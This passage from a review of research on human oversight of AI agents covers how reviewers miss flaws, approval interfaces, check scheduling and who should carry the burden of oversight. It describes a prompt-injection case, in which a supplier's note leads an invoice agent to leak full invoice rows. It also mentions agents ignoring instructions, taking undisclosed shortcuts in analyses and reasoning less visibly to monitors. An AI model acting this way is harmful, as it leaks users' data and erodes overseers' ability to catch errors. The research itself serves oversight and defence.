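Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional programming or data science experience. The participants reviewed eight analyses of a television maker's sales figures. A language model had written and run the code for the analyses, and participants saw plain-language accounts of the methods and results. The researchers had corrected these accounts where necessary to match the code.

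The study strongly encouraged participants to be critical. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus of 75% of base pay.

Even so, no flaw was obvious to all ten participants, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Spotting many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. For example, the AI ignored holidays when it tried to explain sudden peaks in sales, and most participants missed this even though seasonal sales are basic marketing knowledge. They had the necessary expertise but did not apply it to an unfamiliar kind of analysis.

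Participants noticed something wrong in the text more often than something missing from it. For example, nobody named the other factors the AI should have considered when predicting sales.

Clearer presentation helped people notice one fairly obvious flaw. The AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey of 18 people, eight of nine noticed when the researchers had divided the account of the AI's work into steps. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine did.

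On some other tasks, people who saw alternatives found more flaws, though usually not the ones the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have made people think harder in general. Each group had only nine people, so this is weak evidence.

Every analysis had at least one flaw, so the surveys cannot show how often such reviewers would object to sound work. Some of the reviewers' objections were mistaken. One manager thought the AI should use more data to test its model than to build it, the reverse of normal practice.

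### Approving a plan

People can also review an agent's plan before it acts, when mistakes are still easy to fix. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. An agent built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the others could only read them. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

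Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and the group, and 3% to 19% distrusted a sound one. Both figures average about 13%, a d′ of roughly zero, so these participants apparently could not tell the flawed plans from the sound ones.

That is slightly unfair to them, because a flawed plan did not always fail. The plan for the credit card bill led to a correct result more than 70% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The clearest test is a plan for two currency exchanges, which never worked unless someone changed it. The plan put both exchanges into one main step, but the agent could perform only one action per main step, so it left one exchange out. Of the people who could not edit this plan, 11% in one group and 20% in the other distrusted it.

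Participants who could edit the plans had learned in a tutorial that each main step becomes a single action, and they had a button for splitting a step in two. The rule was a simplified causal model that covered the exact fault they faced, yet only 10% to 13% of them got a correct result. Most seem to have learned the rule but not applied it. The study had no comparison group that could edit the plans but had not learned the rule, so the lesson may still have helped a few people.

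Editing also made all three sound plans worse on average. In the alarm task, success rates were 95% and 89% in the groups that could not edit the plan, and 75% and 82% in the groups that could. People who feel obliged to improve a plan may damage one that needs no changes.

A sound plan did not guarantee a good result either. In the task of planning a trip to Japan, the agent's plan was correct, but while carrying it out, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people check and correct each action helped, but it also made the work more demanding. Only 22% to 23% of the people who could do this got the right trip, compared with 3% to 6% of those who could not.

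### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are website designs meant to push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and recruited 22 adults through social media and word of mouth. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording to think, or skip the rest of it if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

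People avoided 10 of the 16 patterns more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. (The researchers' figure of 14 improvements seems to include the four ties.) But much of the improvement came from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a human overseer, it avoided 11 of the patterns. It stopped to ask the user at the other five, so those five best show what the overseer contributed.

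| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

The improvement on harmful defaults is encouraging because the residency box is also a default that costs the user money, but it does not show that people recognised the manipulation. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping the agent for any reason usually avoided the dark pattern. Because all 16 websites were manipulative, the improvement could reflect either better detection or a general readiness to stop the agent.

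Participants' own reports suggest they noticed less when overseeing the agent. In 66% of cases they said they had noticed no manipulation, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They tended to look only at what the agent was looking at. One participant said of the products the agent had not chosen, "I did not even see other ones."

Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent did what it did. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Such a guess can replace a check, because a user who believes the product is the cheapest has little reason to compare prices. Tang and colleagues add that interpreting the agent left people with less attention for the website.

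### Checks that miss the fault

Most of these studies recorded whether people found an error, but not how they looked for it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed the search more closely in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people who could program in Python to supervise a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a fault that the automatic tests did not reveal. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

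One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To find the fault by testing, a participant had to think of checking refunds, enter one, and recognise from the result that the program was wrong.

Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In 40, they examined something that could plausibly go wrong in that task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. Another two fixes came from other kinds of checking, for a total of 28, or 39% of attempts.

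More attempts therefore failed at the early step of choosing what to test than at any later step. In 23 attempts, participants checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" its own code. They were trying but didn't know where to look. Most people who tested the right thing went on to find the fault.

Skill in the task seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no significant difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. If experience with agents helps this little, the technology-company employees who tested Magentic-UI may have had less of an advantage over ordinary users than their background suggests. The researchers did not test whether participants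 knew how agents work, which is different from having experience with them.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had missed an error. When they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a similar result for 86 programmers who judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at a given point in a program. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases.

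### What changes as agents improve

Agents have become much better since most of these studies, and their faults have changed. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for accounts of failures. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which an agent ignored instructions or departed from the expected plan fell from 31% to 21%. A growing share involved agents that kept running without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail, and they leave out failures that nobody noticed.

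The same researchers asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of 23 kinds of failure. The kinds they rated most serious were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and the study did not test whether users could detect the failures. But if the ratings are right, the failures that users catch may lead them to underestimate how serious the others are.

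As failures become rarer, a reviewer's objections are less likely to be correct. Take the overseer from the earlier invented example, who catches 60% of faulty runs and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones. When 200 of 1,000 runs are faulty, 120 of her 280 objections are correct. If the agent improves until only 10 of 1,000 runs are faulty, 6 of her 204 objections will be correct. After enough mistaken objections, she has good reason to object less often, and will then miss more of the remaining faults.

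She is still better off with the new agent. The old one would have left her with 80 undetected faults in 1,000 runs, while the new one would leave ten even if she caught none. Weaker supervision of a better agent does more harm only if the remaining faults are much more serious, such as the loss of a company's database rather than overpriced tickets.

Attention may also fade quickly when nothing goes wrong. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks ended with an explicit message that the code was wrong. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits how people described themselves in the same researchers' interviews. One described checking an AI's work at first and then becoming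 "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job.

Agents are also taking on longer jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them in software. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. A model still fails half of the tasks at its time horizon, and the person reviewing its work now has far more to check at once.

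Longer jobs can cancel out an improvement in reliability. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and a job takes ten steps. If mistakes are independent and the agent never corrects them, about one job in ten will contain a mistake. If a better agent makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps but takes on jobs of 500 steps, about four jobs in ten will contain a mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are too high. But the reviewer's search is still harder, because she has to find one bad step among 500 instead of one among ten.

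The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The trace may therefore be less useful to a reviewer looking for errors than it used to be.

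## Training and interface designs that direct attention to failures

Many reviewers who missed an agent's errors were trying hard but looking in the wrong place. Training might teach them where to look, and a better display might show them the relevant fact when they need it. Researchers have tested both approaches since the 1990s, but they have measured how well people predict or how fast they work more often than how many faults they catch.

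### Predicting what a system will do

Some airlines have dealt with complicated automation by teaching pilots a few set procedures and discouraging anything else. Mauro and colleagues, whose questionnaire revealed large gaps in pilots' knowledge, argue that this leaves pilots unprepared for situations the procedures don't cover. They recommend teaching four facts about each mode:

- what the automation controls, such as the aircraft's pitch or thrust
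- which data about the aircraft's current state it uses
- which target it pursues, and where that target comes from
- what it does when it reaches the target or fails to

The fourth fact explains one of the surprises in their questionnaire. A controller assigns a new runway, the pilot enters it correctly, and the aircraft keeps flying straight. The flight computer steers along a stored route by comparing that route with the aircraft's position. But approach procedures belong to particular runways, so changing the runway can leave a gap in the route. At a gap, the computer may hold the last heading. A pilot who knew all of this except the last rule would expect a turn.

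The same four facts would fit on a card for the user of an email agent. This one describes an invented agent:

| | Mode: reply without asking |
|---|---|
| What it controls | Replies sent from the user's account |
| Which data it uses | The new message, earlier messages in the thread and the user's instructions, but no phone calls or conversations |
| Which target it pursues | A reply that answers every question the sender asked |
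| What it does next | Sends the reply if it has all the answers; if a detail is missing, usually picks a plausible one and sends the reply anyway |

Suppose a plumber offers to come on Tuesday or Thursday, and the user will be away on Tuesday but has told only her sister, not the agent. She learns from the card that the agent may accept Tuesday. She can add the dates she will be away to the instructions or choose a mode in which the agent asks her first.

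Mauro and colleagues recommend the four facts but did not test them. For an agent, the card would also mix firm rules with tendencies. A developer could state exactly whether the agent sends without asking, but how it fills in a missing detail might change with the next version of the language model.

### A display that names the behaviour

Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, tested training and a new display together for the MD-11, an airliner whose automatic climb and descent followed 289 rules. Its mode display used words such as "PITCH" and "IDLE" to show how the aircraft was controlling its speed and altitude. Pilots had to work out the purpose of each manoeuvre themselves, and that pair of words covered more than three different behaviours.

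Two of these behaviours were easy to confuse. If the aircraft had started down late, it sped up to get back to its ideal path. If the planned path was too steep, it held its speed until the path became shallower. The display looked the same in both cases apart from the target speed. The new display, called the G-FMA, labelled the two behaviours "late descent" and "descent overspeed". A pilot who sees "late descent" has reason to check whether the aircraft will meet its next altitude limit.

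Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots, divided into three groups, flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. The first group had the ordinary display and no extra training. The second took a computer course on the automation that lasted up to two hours, and the third took the course and also flew with the G-FMA. The researchers stopped the simulator eight times to ask what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. Pilots also assembled the next mode display from sliding strips.

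| Average score | Ordinary display | Course only | Course and G-FMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the next display | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Questions about the current situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Questions about the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |

The G-FMA group did significantly better than the untrained group on the first two measures. The course alone made no significant difference, but each group had about nine pilots, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Feary and colleagues conclude that pilots need a display that connects what they have learned to their current task.

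The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair. Pilots with the G-FMA had to choose one label where the others had to choose two, and the questions used the same labels as the new display. But the G-FMA group had flown the MD-11 for an average of only 604 hours, compared with 1,672 for the untrained group. Nobody flew with the new display without taking the course, so the study can't show how much the display would help on its own. It also tested prediction, and a pilot who can predict the next mode still has to notice when the wrong one appears.

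### Practice with immediate feedback

Several of the same researchers designed a web-based tutor to turn facts about the autopilot into habits. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes exercises that begin with an instruction from air traffic control, such as to climb to 6,000 feet. The pilot chooses an action on a simulated control panel, then predicts which mode display will appear and what the autopilot will do. The tutor corrects mistakes immediately.

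Labels beside the controls show what each one would do at that moment, which the real cockpit doesn't. Turning the vertical speed wheel during a climb normally sets how fast the aircraft approaches its target altitude. Once the autopilot has begun to level off, the same movement makes the aircraft fly away from the target. The label changes to show this, and the screen shows the region where levelling off begins. This information was missing in the altitude-capture incident. These aids fade as the pilot improves.

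Sherry and colleagues derived the exercises from the autopilot's own software, which let them include rare cases that a manual might leave out. They also suggested repeating the exercises between flights, because pilots tend to forget rules they seldom need. They had planned but not yet run an experiment comparing the tutor with ordinary manuals, so its effect had not been measured.

Agent permissions would suit this kind of practice. An exercise could set the email tool in a simulated inbox to "Always allow", then have the user switch the agent to Manual mode and predict what happens next. A user who expects an approval request would see the message go out without one, and no one would be harmed. The tutor's method works less well for the language model itself, because nobody can list the model's rules.

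### Learning where a system fails

A person who knows a system's error boundary, the line between cases it gets right and cases it gets wrong, can save attention for the doubtful cases. In a 2019 study of how people learn this boundary, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had participants play factory workers checking objects for defects. For each object, an AI recommended an answer that participants could accept or replace with their own work. The AI's mistakes depended on the object's features, and participants had to discover the pattern from feedback.

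People did better when a short rule described the boundary, when the AI failed on every object the rule covered rather than only some, and when they had fewer features to consider. Agents are usually difficult in all three respects. Their users also seldom get feedback after each decision, and get none on errors that nobody discovers.

The same research group pointed out that improving a model can make a user's knowledge of where it fails wrong. Suppose a buyer's agent makes no mistakes on 100 museum bookings but gets 40 of 100 train bookings wrong. She learns to check every train booking and, if she is careful, catches all 40 errors. After an update, the agent gets five of each kind wrong. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 95%, but she still checks only the train bookings and misses the five museum errors. Bansal and colleagues proposed training new versions to avoid mistakes on cases that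 the old version handled correctly.

Users may not notice such a change by themselves. In *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people completed two data-analysis tasks, one with a weaker AI model and one with a stronger one, without being told which was which. The weaker model set off 27% more warnings, but the researchers found no evidence that participants could reliably tell the two apart. The sample was small and participants used each model for only one task, but the result suggests that companies should tell users when an update changes where an agent fails.

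People learn a system's limits faster by being told about them than by discovering them, but they still have to apply what they learn. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people learned that each main step of a plan allowed only one action, yet few repaired a plan that broke this rule. By contrast, drivers who had read about the limits of their cruise control paid more attention when those limits mattered. The drivers could see when a limit applied, for example from the kind of road or vehicle, whereas a line in a written plan may not stand out.

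### Making people think before they accept

Interfaces can also slow people down to make them think about a decision. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs with an AI that advised people on replacing an ingredient in a meal. Depending on the design, people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. However, people tended to dislike the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

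The experiment is useful background, but reviewing an agent's run differs from choosing an ingredient. People can form an opinion about a meal before seeing any advice, but they often delegate a whole errand to avoid working out the answer themselves. Later results also suggest that effort isn't enough if people don't know where to direct it. The ten business users in Virk and Liu's study had to restate each AI analysis in their own words before criticising it, and all of them still missed serious flaws.

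A more specific prompt might direct that effort better. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how a computational biology researcher checks an agent's analysis of walking fruit flies. He looks at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He can see this in a moment without reading the agent's code.

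A graph can look right even when the analysis behind it is faulty. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one. If an agent confuses the two conventions, every label shifts by one frame, but the graph still looks plausible. In another task, an agent was supposed to average the speeds of a group of flies but used the speed of a single fly instead. Its answer happened to fall within the accepted range, so the team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had reached its answer.

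People can also check an agent's work on everyday tasks without knowing anything about language models. For example, someone reviewing a holiday booking can compare the number of hotel nights with the number of nights between the flights, and an interface could show the two numbers side by side. The requirements-and-assumptions display for Magentic-UI took a related approach by listing what the agent had assumed. Neither kind of check helps much if it leaves out the relevant fact.

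### Choosing when to check

Many agents ask users to review their work only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents this way, and seven disliked it. Participants usually checked whether the final screenshot matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they searched the record from the beginning for the first mistake, explained the correction, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

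The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for scheduling checks. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time still needed is

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(i, m) + F(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- C(j) is the time the check takes
- P(i, j) is the probability that all the steps since the last check are correct
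- Q(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m
- D(i, m) is the time to search from the last verified step to the mistake
- F(m) is the time to explain the correction
- R(m, j) is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j
- V is the expected time remaining from a given step under the best schedule

V(i) is therefore the smallest value of T(i, j) over all choices of j. A program finds the best checkpoints by working backwards from the end of the task, where no time remains after a successful final check.

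Most of the benefit comes from having less work to redo. Suppose a ten-step shopping task goes wrong at step 2 and each step takes 20 seconds to redo, as the researchers assumed for shopping. With a check only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. An extra check after step 5 reduces this to four steps, or 80 seconds. If the mistake is at step 9, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the extra check only saves some time searching for the mistake.

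Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who used simulated agents to shop, edit images and play a cooking game. Each person completed seven tasks, six of which contained an error. The extra checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Time fell by about 29% for tasks with early errors and 2% for tasks with errors in the middle, but rose by 4.5% for tasks with late errors. Although people checked more often, each check took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the extra checks.

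Participants' ideas about when to check did not always match the agent's error rate. Many considered shopping tasks trivial and expected to check the agent less often on those tasks. But the researchers estimated that the shopping agent got each step right only 87.5% of the time, so an eight-step task would go wrong about two times in three (1 − 0.875⁸ ≈ 0.66). A schedule based on measured error rates can correct for this misjudgement, provided someone updates the rates when the agent changes.

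The model makes the large assumption that a person who checks the work always sees whether it is correct. Reviewers of Magentic-UI rejected only about half of its wrong outputs, so real checks would save less time and let some errors through. The experiment measured time and preference. Most participants agreed that the extra checks reduced errors, but the experiment does not show how many faults people missed with each schedule.

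The model also measures only time, but a wrong flight booking can cost money, and nobody can take back an email that has reached the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues recommend requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems. The check must come first because finding a mistake afterwards, even quickly, may not help.

### Warnings that lead to a repair

A person who suspects a problem still has to find its cause and tell the agent what to change. MUSE, a second AI system that monitors a data-analysis agent, helps with both. It divides the agent's log into stages, describes each at five levels of detail, and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. The user can ask why a warning appeared, choose among suggested repairs, or have MUSE run a separate check on a result.

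Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary sales manager who wants to forecast demand. He sees a warning that the agent has deleted every row with a missing value, including early sales records that might still be useful. MUSE offers three ways to revise the step, and he chooses to keep the incomplete rows. He doesn't have to understand the code or write the correction himself.

The study's 15 participants, most of whom were not experts in programming or agents, each worked with one of three interfaces. Five saw the agent's raw log, five used a simpler tool that summarised the log and displayed warnings, and five used MUSE. The two tools detected problems in the same way, but people fixed an average of 2.8 warnings with MUSE and 0.8 with the simpler tool. If those averages are per person, MUSE's users fixed about 14 of 36 warnings, and the simpler tool's users fixed about four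 of 39.

Participants completed nine of ten tasks successfully with each tool, compared with five of ten using the raw log. The additional repairs made no visible difference to the success rate, but ten tasks per group are too few to detect a modest difference. MUSE's users trusted their results much more than the other two groups did. That trust may have been justified, but the experiment did not test whether they trusted correct results more than wrong ones.

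Unchecked assumptions about the data, such as what a column meant, made up 56% of the agents' recurring mistakes. Yet participants requested only two revisions in response to warnings about the meaning of the data or the subject, compared with seven for warnings about method. Chen and colleagues suggest that people act on warnings that come with a clear fix but hesitate when a warning requires knowledge of the subject.

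Participants worked with other people's data, so they often couldn't know what a column meant. A shop manager analysing her own sales might recognise the mistake at once. Warnings about assumptions are therefore more promising for personal errands than this study suggests, as long as they concern something the user knows. Asking "Should I remove the incomplete records?" passes the problem to someone who may not understand it. Chen and colleagues recommend that such questions also explain which data the action would affect and how the choice would change the result.

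### Approval requests that state the consequence

An approval request usually describes only the next action, which can look harmless even when the whole sequence does something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles invoices and may send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoice rows into a file. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so the user sees no reason in the request to refuse.

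The researchers' interface shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a note that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The user can open the events that support this note. The interface leaves the user to decide whether the action breaks the rule. Its facts come from a separate recorder of the agent's actions, so it does not rely on the agent's own account of its work.

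Hossain and colleagues tested the idea on 80 volunteers recruited through social media, assigning each person one of four interfaces. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The values of d′ and c below are estimates from the published percentages.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
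| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

People with more information were better at distinguishing unsafe requests from legitimate ones (higher sensitivity) and also objected more readily (a change in criterion). Most of the experiments on explanations did not show both effects. Reviewers with a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, which is a poor result for the kind of approval button many products use.

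Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The last two interfaces contained the same information, so the difference between them shows the effect of stating the consequence. Stating it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each interface, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

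The statements in this experiment were also always correct. Wrong or incomplete statements could make people less careful, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study that includes some. Half of the requests were unsafe, and people might stop reading the statements if only one request in a thousand were. Even so, the approach gives users a simplified causal account of each action, which they can compare directly with what they wanted.

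### Who should carry the burden

All of these remedies still depend on someone paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers and organisations have left nearly all oversight to users while making it harder to do. Users have to judge each action, follow the agent's plan and foresee side effects while pursuing their own goals. After enough approval requests, they may stop reading them.

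They add that extended use weakens the abilities that oversight requires. This is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. People who use an agent for an unfamiliar task may never learn enough about the task to supervise the agent. The argument is strong for skills that need regular practice, but much of the evidence comes from older automation and other uses of AI. Few studies have measured how months of supervising an agent affect a person's ability to catch its errors.

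Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add well-placed pauses and help users recover their understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want organisations to rotate overseers, maintain their skills in the task and train them to recognise fatigue. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly recommends that institutions arrange regular practice without AI, just as airlines have pilots practise flying without the autopilot. It also argues that rules should require "a demonstrated ability to override the system", because a reviewer's presence alone proves little.

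Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see its work clearly and have real control over it. Companies tend to add pause buttons and confirmation requests because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. In one case they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user who approves work under such conditions may be blamed for a failure she had little chance to prevent.

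Researchers drawing on fieldwork in an expert laboratory recommend that companies that build agents connect each part of a result to the steps behind it, explain the available controls, and select information to suit the user and the task. They also recommend that organisations that use agents obtain access to records and independent reviews, and give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. The researchers did not compare organisations that follow these recommendations with those that don't.

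Someone using an agent at home often has no such organisation. The woman buying aquarium tickets can't hand over to a colleague when she is tired or demand an independent review. She depends on the company that built the agent to choose safe defaults, enforce limits and make mistakes reversible. The case for moving the burden away from individuals is therefore strongest for people not covered by workplace arrangements.

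Yet no company can take over the whole task, because only the user knows some of the relevant facts. In the formative study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent might choose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport connections, and only the user could say whether that was a mistake. Users also discover what they want along the way. One participant said that if the agent had stopped earlier, "maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were".

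Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence that software detects violations better when it can compare an agent's actions with the user's instructions. They tested the software behind their interface without human reviewers, and it detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. When they removed the comparison and left only general warnings about sensitive actions, it detected 30, and false alarms on legitimate actions rose from five to 15 out of 120.

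Passi and Singh also say that users remain necessary, so the disagreement is mostly about which work to give them. Once a user has stated a limit, software can often enforce it without her continued attention. When Hossain and colleagues' software could block actions, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks, compared with 52 when the software could not. The agent still completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

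However, blocking every uncertain case reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 77% when records of the agent's actions were incomplete. The researchers suggest passing uncertain cases to the user and stating exactly what evidence is missing, but have not yet tested whether people would judge those cases well.
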